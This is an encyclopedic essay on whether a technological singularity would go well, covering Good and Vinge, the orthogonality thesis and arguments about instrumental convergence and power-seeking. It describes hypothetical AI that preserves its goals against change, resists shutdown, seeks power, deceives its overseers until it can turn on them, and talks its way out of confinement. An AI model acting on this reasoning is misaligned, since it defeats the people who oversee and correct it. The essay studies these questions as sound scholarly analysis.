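# Whether a technological singularity would turn out well, and whether people can foresee it

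## What a technological singularity is and what is in dispute

A technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which greater-than-human intelligence takes over the development of technology and people's models of human affairs stop working. In the usual account, engineers build a machine that is better than they are at designing machines, and change then becomes faster than any in recorded history. Other accounts start from implants or drugs that raise human intelligence. Nobody knows whether such a point will come. People who think it might come disagree about whether it would go well for humans, and about whether anyone living before it can say much on that question.

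For decades the idea was discussed mainly in science fiction, internet forums and popular books. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers complained that academics had neglected the subject, which he attributed to its speculative flavour. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, "is starting to happen across the industry". Later that month the United States and China agreed to hold talks called the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*.

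### From von Neumann to Vinge

The word "singularity" entered the discussion through an obituary, Ulam's (1958) *John von Neumann*. Ulam recalled a conversation with his friend and fellow mathematician about the quickening pace of technology, which seemed to be nearing "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form. Ulam was paraphrasing, since he put quotation marks around the remark just before this one but not around this one, and he did not say which of them chose the word. He did not mention thinking machines in the passage.

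In mathematics, an essential singularity is a point where a function behaves so wildly that no value assigned there would fit the values around it. For example, exp(1/x) grows without limit as x approaches zero from above, but approaches zero as x approaches zero from below. Ulam does not say whether von Neumann had anything this precise in mind.

The statistician I. J. Good introduced machines into the idea of a singularity. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), he argued that once a machine is good enough, people can use it to design a better one, and an "explosion" follows. He thought this might end in utopia or in the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem. The important thing, he thought, was to give them the aim of serving people.

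Good (1962) described the steps in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. People would first build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Spending many times as much should then buy the latent intelligence of a human baby, and spending a little more should buy that of a baby Newton. They would educate this machine, teach it its own construction, and ask it for a larger and far more economical design. Good used "explosive" to mean development far faster than any science had yet seen. He wanted the machines to be "properly 'motivated'", and he wanted the world to end up with only one, under United Nations control, because several might come into conflict.

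Later writers repeat an argument from Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided the machine is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

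Writers often leave out Good's condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to control it. Chalmers's quotation of the passage stops just before it, although he goes on to discuss the dangers at length. An article on Gizmodo notes that writers often omit the condition and equally neglect the paper's first sentence, in which Good declared that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Good therefore thought that people needed the machine, but he did not take its obedience for granted. His condition is also odd, because people would have to learn from the machine how to control it, so it would have to be docile before they could control it. In the paper's abstract, Good said he could not guess what principles the later machines, made by other machines, would follow. His paper therefore already raises both of the questions now in dispute, whether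 a singularity would turn out well (in the condition) and whether people can foresee it (in the abstract).

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, made "singularity" the standard name. The first quotation in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry comes from his 1983 piece for *Omni* magazine, which likened the coming change to the centre of a black hole, where nobody can see in. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), presented at a symposium sponsored by NASA, gave a fuller account. It defined the singularity as a point where people have to discard their models because a new reality has taken over. Vinge saw four ways to get there: computers that "wake up", large networks that wake up together with their users, interfaces so close that the user and the machine amount to one superhuman mind, and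 biological improvement of the human brain.

Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity. He thought von Neumann still had ordinary progress in mind, which by itself would bring only a glut of technical riches that society never properly absorbs. Vinge quoted Good's condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to control it, but thought little of it. He wrote that such a machine would not be humanity's tool, any more than people are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees.

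### Three meanings of the word

By the 2000s, people were using "singularity" for several different claims. In *Three Major Singularity Schools* (2007), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky tried to separate them into three schools, each with a modest core claim and a bolder strong claim.

The first meaning is accelerating change. On this view, technology helps people develop more technology, so change is faster today than it was 500 years ago, and people who expect the next few decades to resemble the last few will be wrong. In the strong version, the acceleration follows smooth curves, usually exponential, so forecasters can predict fairly precisely when a given technology will arrive. Yudkowsky's main example of an advocate is the inventor Ray Kurzweil.

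An intelligence explosion is a narrower idea about a mechanism. Intelligence produces technology, and if that technology can raise intelligence, each can keep increasing the other. The strong version compares this process to a nuclear chain reaction, where the outcome depends on how many further improvements each improvement sets off. If the average is 0.9, one initial improvement leads to ten in all and the process dies out. If the average stays above 1, the process grows until it meets a physical limit. Forethought's more recent *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes between AI systems that improve only AI software, systems that also improve chip technology, and systems that also take over chip production. The third type has the longest delays because it requires building factories.

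The third meaning, which Yudkowsky calls the event horizon, is a point in the future beyond which present models give no useful forecast. Its core claim is that a world with smarter-than-human minds will be far stranger than most science fiction. The stronger claim is that such a world is absolutely unpredictable, because predicting what a smarter mind will do would take a mind at least as smart. Vinge held this view, telling *Wired* in 1995 that things past the singularity are "completely unknowable". The interview is in Elon University's collection of predictions.

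Each of the three claims can be true without the other two. If no machine ever exceeds human ability, but human inventors with better tools keep shortening the time between inventions, change will accelerate without an intelligence explosion, and a careful forecaster can still predict its course. An intelligence explosion could also come after decades of stagnation, if one discovery enabled machines to design better machines. People might still know something about its result, such as what the builders had designed the first systems to do.

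A prediction horizon without an intelligence explosion is harder to imagine, but a worry Good raised in 1962 suggests an example. He feared that a selfish machine might not want to replace itself with a much better one, though he thought this could be solved by letting the machine improve itself instead, for example by growing larger. A single machine that was smarter than any living person but stayed in its present form would not start an explosion, and would not necessarily speed up technology in general. By Vinge's reasoning, people still could not predict what it would do.

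Yudkowsky observed that the core claims support one another, while the strong claims tend to conflict. For example, a forecast that extends today's trend in computer chips past the arrival of superhuman AI to the year 2099 contradicts the strong horizon claim, which holds that nobody can make such predictions. It also contradicts the strong explosion claim, because progress should outpace the trend once minds faster than human ones do the engineering. Evidence for one meaning of "singularity" therefore does not carry over to the others. A chart of steady exponential growth supports accelerating change, but the longer the curve stays reliable, the weaker the case that the future is unpredictable.

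### Intelligence, speed and goals

In this literature, "intelligence" usually means the ability to reach goals in many kinds of situation with limited time and materials. A superintelligence is a system that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every intellectual task. Chalmers requires it to be at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. He measures intelligence by behaviour alone, so a system with no inner experience could qualify. The whole argument assumes that such a property exists and can be compared between a person and a machine, which he admits is open to question.

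He also separates intelligence from speed. In a speed explosion each generation of machines thinks faster than the last without thinking any better; in an intelligence explosion each generation thinks better. One of his examples combines the two. A machine takes two years to produce a successor that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent. The successor does the same work in one year, its own successor in six months, and the total time is

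2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years,

by which time there have been infinitely many generations. Physics forbids the infinity, as Chalmers says, but he sees no sign that human thought is anywhere near the physical limits. It is worth stopping the series after ten steps. Just under four years have gone by. The newest machine is 1,024 times as fast as the first and about 2.6 times as intelligent, on whatever scale gives "10%" a meaning. Without the gain in speed, the same gain in intelligence would take twenty years. Most of what the loop delivers early on, with these numbers, is speed.

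Vinge used the term *weak superhumanity* for a human-like mind running very fast, and he thought even this form would be impossible to confine. He asked his readers to imagine being locked in a house, with only limited communication with the outside, by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. One day for the masters would be about 2,700 years for the prisoner, and Vinge had little doubt that the prisoner would eventually come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set the prisoner free.

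*Strong superhumanity* is a different kind of mind. To illustrate the difference, Vinge asked whether a dog's mind, run at enormous speed through a thousand years of dog life, would arrive at a single human insight. He clearly thought it would not, unless someone first rewired the dog's mind. He conceded that it is hard to say what strong superhumanity would be like, but thought that the best guesses about the world after a singularity have to start from it, while most speculation tacitly assumes the weak form.

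The two forms have very different implications for people. A fast human-like mind would presumably have human concepts, and perhaps recognisably human motives, so people could in principle follow its reasoning if it slowed down to explain. Neither assumption is safe for the strong form. The distinction may not last, though, because a fast mind with thousands of years to think could study its own construction and might redesign itself into the strong form.

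A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps to reach a final goal. For someone who takes a dull job to pay for a sailing boat, the job is an instrumental goal and sailing may be a final one. Good's advice to give machines the aim of serving people could refer to either kind of goal. A machine could serve people as its final goal, or it could serve them because they control its electricity. The two machines might behave identically for years, but they would behave differently once the second no longer needed anyone's electricity.

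If intelligence is defined as the ability to reach goals, whatever those goals are, then a system that is very good at reaching cruel ones is highly intelligent. Some philosophers would object that a mind that understood enough would also see which goals are worth having. Defining intelligence this way cannot refute them, because their claim is about what understanding does to a mind, whether or not that understanding is called intelligence.

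### Two questions and three claims

Their objection concerns the first of the two questions in dispute, which is whether greater intelligence brings good outcomes. Chalmers's list of what is at stake includes a cure for every known disease, an end to poverty, and the end of the human race. Vinge doubted that extinction was the most frightening possibility, and pointed to how people treat animals. The second question is whether people can anticipate the transition at all, or whether they lack even a concept of what they are facing. The two answers are connected, because arguing that a singularity would go well or badly means making a forecast. Anyone who denies that forecasts are possible therefore rejects the basis of both the optimistic and the pessimistic arguments.

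Three claims about the outcome sound similar and often pass for one another:

- **A good outcome is not guaranteed.** Its probability is below 1. To establish this it is enough to describe one credible route to a bad result.
- **A good outcome is unlikely.** Its probability is low, certainly below one half. This takes a weighing of the bad routes against the good ones, which is a far larger job.
- **The outcome cannot be known.** This is a claim about the forecasters. In a mild form it says only that nobody can tell which outcome will happen, as nobody can tell how a die will fall, and a person can accept it and still give odds. In a severe form it denies that anyone has grounds for odds of any kind.

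If a singularity would probably go badly, then a good outcome is not guaranteed, but the reverse does not follow, since even an outcome with a 95% chance of being good is not guaranteed. A common mistake is to move from "nothing ensures that this will go well" to "this will probably go badly" without weighing how likely each outcome is. In its severe form, the claim that people cannot foresee the outcome means that they have no grounds for assigning odds at all. Someone who accepts this cannot consistently say that a good outcome is unlikely, or that it is likely.

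Vinge's own writing mixes forecasts with the claim that the future is unknowable. He can hold that claim and still say that the human race might die out, because that only states a possibility. But he also wrote, without any "might", that the human era will end soon after superhuman intelligence arrives, and that confinement will fail. Those forecasts are justified only if people can foresee some of what follows.

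## The case that greater intelligence does not bring benevolence

The orthogonality thesis holds that an agent with more or less any level of intelligence could have more or less any final goal. It is the starting point of the main argument against expecting a machine far more intelligent than people to be wiser and kinder too. The name compares intelligence and goals to perpendicular axes on a graph, where a point's position along one gives no information about its position along the other. If the thesis is true, people cannot tell from a machine's superintelligence whether it wants what is good for them.

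### The orthogonality thesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the standard statement of this case in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). Like most writers on the subject, he takes intelligence to be skill at reaching goals. That skill is useful for any purpose, so he thinks a superintelligence could care about nothing except counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or making as many paperclips as possible. He suggests that people misjudge how varied minds can be because they compare humans only with other humans. For example, the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem very different, but their brains have the same types of neuron in the same layers, and their minds are very similar compared with the full range of possible minds.

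The words "more or less" cover a few exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory for a complicated goal. A goal also has to affect the system's decisions, which takes some processing power. And a mind that could modify itself and urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

Armstrong writes in *General Purpose Intelligence* that the thesis, "taken literally, is false". He excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, such as wanting to be much less efficient, and goals so complicated that the agent would need twenty years to check what its goal was. His restricted thesis is that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any other final goal. For machines that people could actually build, he defends the weaker claim that high intelligence puts extremely little constraint on an agent's final goals. This claim allows for some goals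 that no intelligent machine could have, but it would still be a mistake to trust a machine just because it was intelligent.

The earlier objection was that a mind which understood enough would see which goals are worth having. This assumes that the mind would then pursue those goals. The 18th-century philosopher David Hume thought that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act, because action also requires a desire. A person can believe that giving to charity is good and still have no desire to give. If Hume was right, a machine could learn every moral truth and still pursue a goal as pointless as counting grains of sand.

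Bostrom argues that the thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong, and he gives three reasons. Beliefs might motivate to some degree, but a strong enough desire could override them, as when a smoker who sincerely believes he should stop lights another cigarette. A machine might also become arbitrarily intelligent without ever forming the beliefs that would motivate it. Finally, engineers might build a powerful system so alien that nothing in it works like a human belief or desire, so a theory about how beliefs motivate people would not apply to it.

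Bostrom also distinguishes intelligence from rationality, which some philosophers think involves more than intelligence. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pains normally, except that he is indifferent to pain on any future Tuesday. The man would choose agony on a Tuesday over the mildest pain on another day. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom takes no side on that, but he points out that the man might plan his life brilliantly around his odd preference, and so could be highly intelligent. Similarly, even if every fully rational agent would recognise moral facts and act on them, a machine might plan superbly without being able to recognise those facts.

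None of this rules out moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or wants. Bostrom defines intelligence narrowly because he wants to predict what machines would do, and a system that plans very well can have enormous effects on the world whether or not a philosopher would call it rational.

### Could people build such machines?

Bostrom argued only briefly for the orthogonality thesis, and Armstrong set out to support it with direct arguments. He begins by noting that scientists are intelligent as a group but differ in character, from the humanitarian Darwin to the vindictive Newton to Ted Kaczynski, a mathematician who became a bomber. This is weak evidence about machines, since all these people had human brains, but the rest of his argument does not depend on it.

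Armstrong first tries to show that superintelligent agents with arbitrary goals can exist. In theory, the best agent for collecting rewards is AIXI, a mathematical construction that maximises whatever reward signal its designer chooses. No computer could carry out AIXI's calculations, so Armstrong imagines giving an agent with the same impossible resources the task of designing a real machine that would pursue some goal G. If the imaginary agent could succeed, then such a machine is possible.

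Anyone who denies that intelligence and goals can vary independently has to hold that there is a goal no efficient machine could ever have. They must also hold that a human society with a million years, vast resources and a strong wish to build a machine with that goal would fail, and that no course of training or evolution could produce one. Armstrong supplies a motive for building a machine with a pointless goal. A powerful and truthful being offers the society great rewards for the design, threatens to destroy everyone if the society fails to produce it, and promises never to use it. It is hard to see why the society would be bound to fail.

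Armstrong sets aside the problem of specifying a goal so that a machine can measure it, which is serious for a goal like human happiness. The omission does not help the optimists' case, because the problem makes complicated good goals harder to install than simple bad ones.

Armstrong's second step concerns machines of roughly human ability that people could build. Some designs keep the goal separate from the rest of the program. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, and the rest of the program looks for the action with the highest expected number, so a programmer can swap in a different function without changing how the program plans. Neural networks and human brains have no such separate part, so he adds arguments that don't depend on one. Human goals range from those of saints to those of serial killers. If people can build human-level machines at all, they can presumably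 build one with any goal that some human has had, for example by copying that person's brain in software. Training could then make the goal more extreme.

Armstrong also suggests putting the equivalent of an employer and an employee into one program. People do many things for money that they would never do otherwise. If one part of a program seeks only reward, and another part rewards it for results, the whole program will pursue whatever the second part measures.

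The third case Armstrong considers is superintelligence, where he thinks the thesis is most vulnerable. People would build a superintelligence, directly or through machines that build other machines, by some process such as repeated self-improvement, and that process might favour certain goals. Under what he calls *convergence*, every superintelligence would end up with one of a small set of goals, whatever its makers intended. *Incompleteness* is a milder possibility, in which no superintelligence built by people could have goals from certain large categories.

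Armstrong argues that the makers of intelligent machines would resist any convergence on kindness. If a dictator wants an obedient superintelligence and suspects that intelligent machines tend to become kind, he will do everything he can to prevent it. Convergence requires him and nearly everyone in his position to fail. Armstrong also asks why failed attempts should all lead to the same few goals, when accidents and faulty programming could just as well produce many different ones. He quotes an online commentator who asked how good a chess computer would have to be before it started feeding the hungry. The joke is a little unfair, because optimists expect kindness to come from general understanding, which a chess program lacks.

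Armstrong's better argument uses an oracle, a superintelligence that only answers questions and does so accurately. A human-level machine whose goal is to make paperclips could ask the oracle what each available action would lead to, then take the one that produces the most paperclips. Together, the two would amount to a superintelligent paperclip maker. Anyone who denies that such a system is possible has to claim that nobody could ever build an oracle, even though every superintelligence must be able to predict the consequences of its own actions.

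He admits that his arguments are weaker against incompleteness, but incompleteness would reassure an optimist only if the missing goals were the harmful ones. He also proposes that a committee of human-level machines check everything a superintelligence does, which would fail if the superintelligence could trick any committee. He does not claim to have proved the thesis for machines that people could build.

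### Why an agent would protect its goals

Bostrom argues that a machine with a bad goal would usually keep it, even after becoming intelligent enough to see how bad it was, because an agent has to use its present goals to decide whether to change them. Suppose a machine's goal is to make paperclips, and it predicts that it will make a million if it keeps this goal and none if it comes to care about people instead. It judges the change only by the number of paperclips, so it keeps the goal, even if it understands that people would prefer the change. Greater intelligence makes it better at foreseeing the loss of paperclips and at preventing it.

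The same reasoning applies to good goals. A machine whose goal is to help patients recover would resist an update that changed its goal to selling pills. Goal preservation therefore makes a machine's starting goal very important, but it gives no reason to expect that goal to be bad.

Bostrom thinks that keeping its final goals unchanged is a more basic motive for software than survival. The loss of one copy may not matter to a program that can copy itself, as long as the other copies pursue the same goal. The argument only covers final goals, since any sensible agent drops an instrumental goal once it stops being useful. Bostrom also lists exceptions. An agent might make keeping its promises a final goal so that others will trust it in a bargain. It might already want to become more compassionate. Or it might discard part of a goal because storing it would take more resources than that part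 is ever likely to be worth.

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), adds another exception. Gallow imagines an agent who wants only to press the left of two buttons as often as possible. Pressing it changes her goal to pressing the right button, and pressing the right button changes her goal back. She cannot press the left button without letting her goal change, so she has no reason to preserve it. Gallow still finds that rational agents are generally biased towards keeping their desires, as Bostrom predicted.

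Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, deny that instrumental rationality requires an agent to keep its goals. It requires an agent to take suitable means to the goals it has. Before a machine built to make paperclips gives up that goal, it may be doing everything the goal requires. Afterwards it no longer has the goal, so it has no need to pursue it. They conclude that abandoning a goal is not in itself a failure to take the required means to a goal the agent has.

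They may be right about what counts as irrational, but we can predict a machine's behaviour without settling that question. A machine that chooses whichever action it expects to produce the most paperclips will reject the option to stop wanting paperclips while it still wants them. The prediction is much less secure for a machine that chooses differently, and people often let their goals drift without much resistance.

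### When better planning harms people

Greater intelligence can help or harm people, depending on the goal it serves. For example, a hospital system might choose between two treatment plans for each patient, picking the one that better serves its own goal with probability *p*. An upgrade raises *p* from 0.60 to 0.95. If the system's goal is the patients' recovery, 95 patients in 100 now get the plan that is better for them, up from 60.

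If the goal is instead to sell pills, and the plan that sells more pills is always worse for the patient, then patients get the better plan only when the system makes a mistake about sales, which has probability 1 − *p*. The upgrade lowers this probability from 0.40 to 0.05, so the number of patients who get the better plan falls from 40 in 100 to 5 in 100. The upgrade improved the system's planning by the same amount in both cases, but here it removed most of the mistakes that had protected some patients.

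The two plans need not always conflict. Let *c* be the share of patients for whom they do, and suppose that for everyone else the plan that sells more pills is also the better treatment. The chance that a patient gets the better plan is then

(1 − *c*) × *p* + *c* × (1 − *p*).

If the plans conflict for 20% of patients, the upgrade raises this chance from 0.56 to 0.77. A more intelligent pill seller is then better for patients on average, although those 20% do much worse than before. The break-even point is *c* = 0.5, above which each improvement in planning makes the average patient worse off.

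So whether a wrong goal makes greater intelligence harmful depends on how often the goal conflicts with what people need and on how much damage each conflict does, which this example leaves out. The share of conflicts may change as the system improves. A mediocre pill-selling system chooses between the plans its designers had in mind, but a brilliant one might think of making patients dependent on the pills.

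### Possible minds and likely minds

The orthogonality thesis is a claim about which minds are possible, not about which minds a given training method is likely to produce. Similarly, most possible arrangements of steel would not hold up a truck, but most bridges do, because engineers do not choose arrangements at random. Bostrom writes in a note that the thesis implies that nearly every combination of intelligence and goal is logically possible, but not that it would be easy to give a superintelligence whatever goal one likes. He also thinks that a machine that only calculates the digits of pi would probably be easier to build than one that values human welfare, but this is a claim about engineering and needs separate evidence.

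The claim about possible minds is enough to show that intelligence does not guarantee a good outcome, because a guarantee fails if even one possible superintelligence is not benevolent. If people could actually build a harmful one, as Armstrong's arguments suggest, then a bad outcome is also a credible possibility, even if careful design might make a good one likely. Armstrong says the thesis is mainly a warning to people who build AI systems that intelligence is not enough, and that they have to deliberately put in the goals they value.

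*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) criticises the thesis as a guide to actual minds. The paper argues that perception, learning and reasoning evolved to help living things survive, so what an organism learns depends on what it needs. On this view, such intelligence has values built in, and scenarios in which a machine turns the Earth into paperclips are unrealistic because they assume that intelligence and values are completely separate. This argument concerns which minds are likely, so it does not refute the claim about which minds are possible. Even if intelligence always comes with values, they need not be good ones. For example, a shark's perception and learning serve its own needs and do nothing to protect a swimmer.

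### Whether most goals favour power

Arguments that a bad outcome is likely, and not just that a good one isn't guaranteed, usually rely on instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals will tend to seek the same means. The means Bostrom lists are self-preservation, goal preservation, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. A machine whose goal is to calculate pi can calculate more digits if it survives, and still more if it has more computers. Even a machine whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips might keep gathering resources to check repeatedly that it had made 32.

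If nearly every goal gives a machine a reason to seek resources and remove threats, then people can predict trouble without knowing its goal. Bostrom points out that humans could be threats to such a machine and are certainly made of physical resources. The pi machine might cooperate with people for years while that was the best way to get more digits, then turn on them as soon as it wasn't. But Bostrom adds that a machine with no easy way to gather resources, or with rivals as powerful as itself, may lose more than it gains by expanding.

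Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, tries to make this argument precise. He imagines an agent that makes a series of choices, with some chance events in between, until it reaches a final outcome. A strategy for making these choices gives each outcome a probability, and he calls this set of probabilities a lottery. A position in the series is more powerful if it lets the agent choose from a wider range of lotteries.

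Tarsney then asks what an agent would do if its goals were random. He assumes that the agent is no more likely to want one outcome than another, that no set of preferences is ruled out in advance, and that the agent is not indifferent between all outcomes. His results depend on what "wider" means. In two of them, he also allows outcomes to be swapped, so that positions with control over different outcomes can be compared. For example, a position with good control over outcomes 1 and 2 seems more powerful than one with poor control over outcomes 3 and 4.

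| How position A compares with position B | What an agent with random goals does |
|---|---|
| A offers every lottery that B offers, and some others | It is more likely to choose A than B, but not certain to |
| A extends B's range in every direction | It chooses A with probability 1 |
| A offers more than B once some outcomes trade places | It is at least as likely to choose A as B |
| A extends B's range in every direction once some outcomes trade places | It is more likely to choose A than B, but not certain to |

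Survival fits this scheme fairly well. A destroyed agent has only one lottery (a set of possible outcomes and their probabilities) left, while a surviving agent can get roughly the same lottery by doing nothing and usually has others too. Most real choices are harder to rank because each option rules out something that another allows.

Tarsney also proves that, on his assumptions about random goals, no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict what such agents will tend to choose. Suppose there are ten outcomes. In position A, the agent can rule out any one outcome and has an equal chance of each of the other nine. In position B, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/4, leaving the others at 1/12 each. An agent that is easy to please, for whom nine outcomes are worth 1 and one is worth 0, expects 1 from A and about 0.92 from B, so it prefers to rule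 out the worst outcome. An agent that is hard to please, for whom one outcome is worth 1 and the rest 0, expects about 0.11 from A and 0.25 from B, so it prefers to make the best outcome more likely. Nobody can say which position a random agent would prefer without knowing which kind of goal is more common.

The prediction is stronger when an agent has a good chance of getting nearly absolute power, which would let it bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Almost any agent that maximises expected utility would find this attractive, unless its prospects were already very good or the attempt would sacrifice too much of what it values. If future machines instead have many rivals of similar strength, Tarsney thinks that instrumental convergence may be of little use in predicting their behaviour. He does not defend the orthogonality thesis or claim that real AI systems will have anything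 like random goals. But he notes that even a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about.

Gallow is more sceptical. He distinguishes what would be valuable to have from what it is rational to pursue. Being a billionaire would help him achieve his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money. A machine whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would likewise waste time if it stopped to gather resources. Some people reply that these drawbacks would be tiny for a superintelligence. Gallow answers that a drawback is something an agent does not want, so this reply assumes something about the machine's desires, which people should not do if they accept the orthogonality thesis.

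He too gives his agent random desires. He finds that in a single choice between two options, she is equally likely to prefer either. With three or more options, there is a bias towards acts that leave less to chance. An act with one certain outcome is as good or as bad as that outcome, while an act with many possible outcomes has a value near the average. The predictable act is therefore more often the best option, and also more often the worst. In one of his examples, three acts have about a 38%, 33% and 29% chance of being chosen. He also finds the bias towards keeping her present desires, and one towards acts that give her more choices later. He finds no general bias towards survival, greater intelligence, technology or resources, and concludes that the biases give at best weak support to the claim that catastrophe is likely.

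Tarsney and Gallow seem to disagree about survival mainly because they describe outcomes differently. Tarsney supposes that an agent could survive, do nothing, and get the same outcome as if it had died. Gallow usually counts these as different outcomes because the machine is alive in only one of them, and an agent with random desires might prefer either. Gallow's description suits an agent that might want anything, while Tarsney's suits one that cares only about some result in the world, such as the number of paperclips, and not about how it comes about. If training mostly produces agents of the second kind, there is more reason to expect them to protect themselves than Gallow's results suggest.

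Sharadin (2024) challenges an earlier step in the argument by asking what it means for an action to promote a goal. He considers two accounts of promotion and argues that accepting either undermines the support for the frightening conclusions.

### From useful power to catastrophe

Even if power is useful for most goals, it does not follow that machines would take it from people. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that writers often run together:

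- Power would help agents with many different goals to achieve them.
- Many intelligent agents are likely to pursue power.
- Many intelligent agents are likely to pursue so much power that, if they succeeded, humanity would lose control of its future permanently and catastrophically.

Only the last of these supports the prediction of disaster, and it is by far the hardest to establish. Thorstad points out that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Anyone who predicts a catastrophe has to show that machines would care so little about such things that they would accept the ruin of humanity to gain power.

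The usual argument that intelligent machines would threaten people is that training gives them the wrong goals. Designers may reward the wrong thing, or a system may learn a goal that works in training and fails elsewhere. Thorstad accepts that both happen. But a system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would also have the wrong goals, and it would threaten no one. The argument works only if the machines' goals are extremely wrong, and he thinks the known examples, many of them from very simple systems, are far less extreme.

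He also criticises a mathematical result that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021, repeating an argument from his earlier working paper, *What power seeking theorems do not show*. Turner and colleagues model a machine as moving between states, each with its own reward. They show that, for most ways of assigning the rewards, the machine does at least as well by keeping its options open. A machine that has shut down stays in one state for ever, so most assignments give it a reason to avoid shutdown.

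Thorstad replies with a thought experiment that replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the machine counts sheep and which it can never leave. Dreamland offers more options than anywhere else, so by the same theorem most machines would tend to go there. If this is right, designers have an easy way to make machines harmless. But if a sensible machine would see that all the states in Dreamland are much the same, then counting states is a poor way to predict what machines do, which also weakens the original argument about shutdown.

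Thorstad's other objection is about which goals a machine could realistically have had. He values helping an old lady across the road at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would describe a man who enjoys robbing old ladies, and adding enough crimes, such as murder and blackmail, would make most ways of assigning the numbers favour a crime. But this does not make it likely that Thorstad would have become a criminal, because his upbringing did not give him values at random. He thinks the same reasoning applies to a machine trained on reasonably good, if imperfect, data.

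These objections do not show that superintelligence would be safe, and Thorstad claims only that the leading arguments for catastrophe fall short. His bank example works because he has other values that hold him back, while Bostrom's paperclip maker has none. Thorstad thinks a superintelligent machine would need far less than perfect moral learning to conclude that shutting itself down was better than disempowering humanity. But reaching this conclusion only takes understanding, and if the orthogonality thesis is true, a machine could reach it and explain it correctly without caring about it.

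## The case that greater intelligence would tend toward good

Some philosophers doubt that a mind could fully understand that an act was wrong and still not care. They think that ethics has right answers, as mathematics does, and that careful thought helps people find them. Defenders of slavery once thought their arguments were good, and better arguments helped defeat them. A mind that reasons far better than any person should then make fewer moral mistakes and, on this view, behave better. Whether better behavior would follow is disputed, but Bostrom accepts the claim about reasoning. He wrote in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) that a superintelligence could easily think better than people about morality, so far as morality is a matter of thinking.

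### The argument from moral truth

The most ambitious version of the case starts from moral realism. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, distinguishes three assumptions in it. The argument needs a fourth assumption to imply anything about how people would fare.

1. There are moral truths.
2. A superintelligence would find them.
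3. Finding them would move it to act on them, strongly enough to override any goal that conflicted with them.
4. Acting on them would be good for people.

If all four are true, the goal that makers give a superintelligence hardly matters, because the superintelligence will drop a bad goal once it understands enough. Häggström remarks on how benign such a universe would be, since its laws would guarantee that any sufficiently intelligent arrangement of matter pushes the world towards the good.

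Relativists and subjectivists reject the first premise, but they need not give up on ethics. Häggström is very sceptical of moral realism, yet he says he argues about ethics almost daily. He cites the philosopher Simon Blackburn, who is as certain as any realist that it is wrong to stomp on babies.

The second premise can fail even if the first is true. Perhaps nobody can grasp what is bad about pain without having felt some, so a machine that feels nothing might miss the most important moral facts. A related doubt, from an article on the publisher's blog (Oxford University Press, 2015), is that even if all rational agents would come to share the same values, this covers only agents with conscious goals and plans. A short-sighted machine could be extremely efficient at achieving its objective without being that kind of agent.

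Followers of Hume reject the third premise because they think a belief can't move anyone to act without a desire. Their opponents usually rely on motivational internalism, the view that anyone who sincerely judges an act right is at least somewhat motivated to do it. Everyday life gives this view some support. If a man says that eating meat is wrong but orders a steak every night without reluctance, his friends will suspect that he doesn't mean it. But being somewhat motivated is not enough for the argument, because a stronger desire can outweigh that motivation, as it does for Bostrom's smoker.

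The second and third premises are also hard to defend together. Suppose a machine answers every question in an ethics examination perfectly and then does something monstrous. An internalist can defend the third premise by saying that the machine knew only which acts people call wrong, and never sincerely judged its own act wrong. But the second premise then requires a superintelligence to make sincere moral judgements in this demanding sense, and skill at predicting and planning does not guarantee that it would.

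Because the argument depends on every premise, moderate doubts about each add up. Someone who gave each of the four premises a 70% chance, assuming that the earlier ones were true, would give the first three together about 34% and all four about 24%. The odds of a good singularity could be higher, since people might also get a good outcome by giving machines good goals from the start.

### Kant and the morality explosion

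In his 2010 paper, Chalmers traces the dispute back to Hume and Immanuel Kant. Hume thought a perfectly rational agent could have any values at all, while Kant thought some values are more rational than others and a fully rational being would be fully moral. If Kant was right, and if intelligence and rationality go together, then an intelligence explosion would bring what Chalmers calls a "morality explosion", and the resulting machines would be as far above people in goodness as in intelligence.

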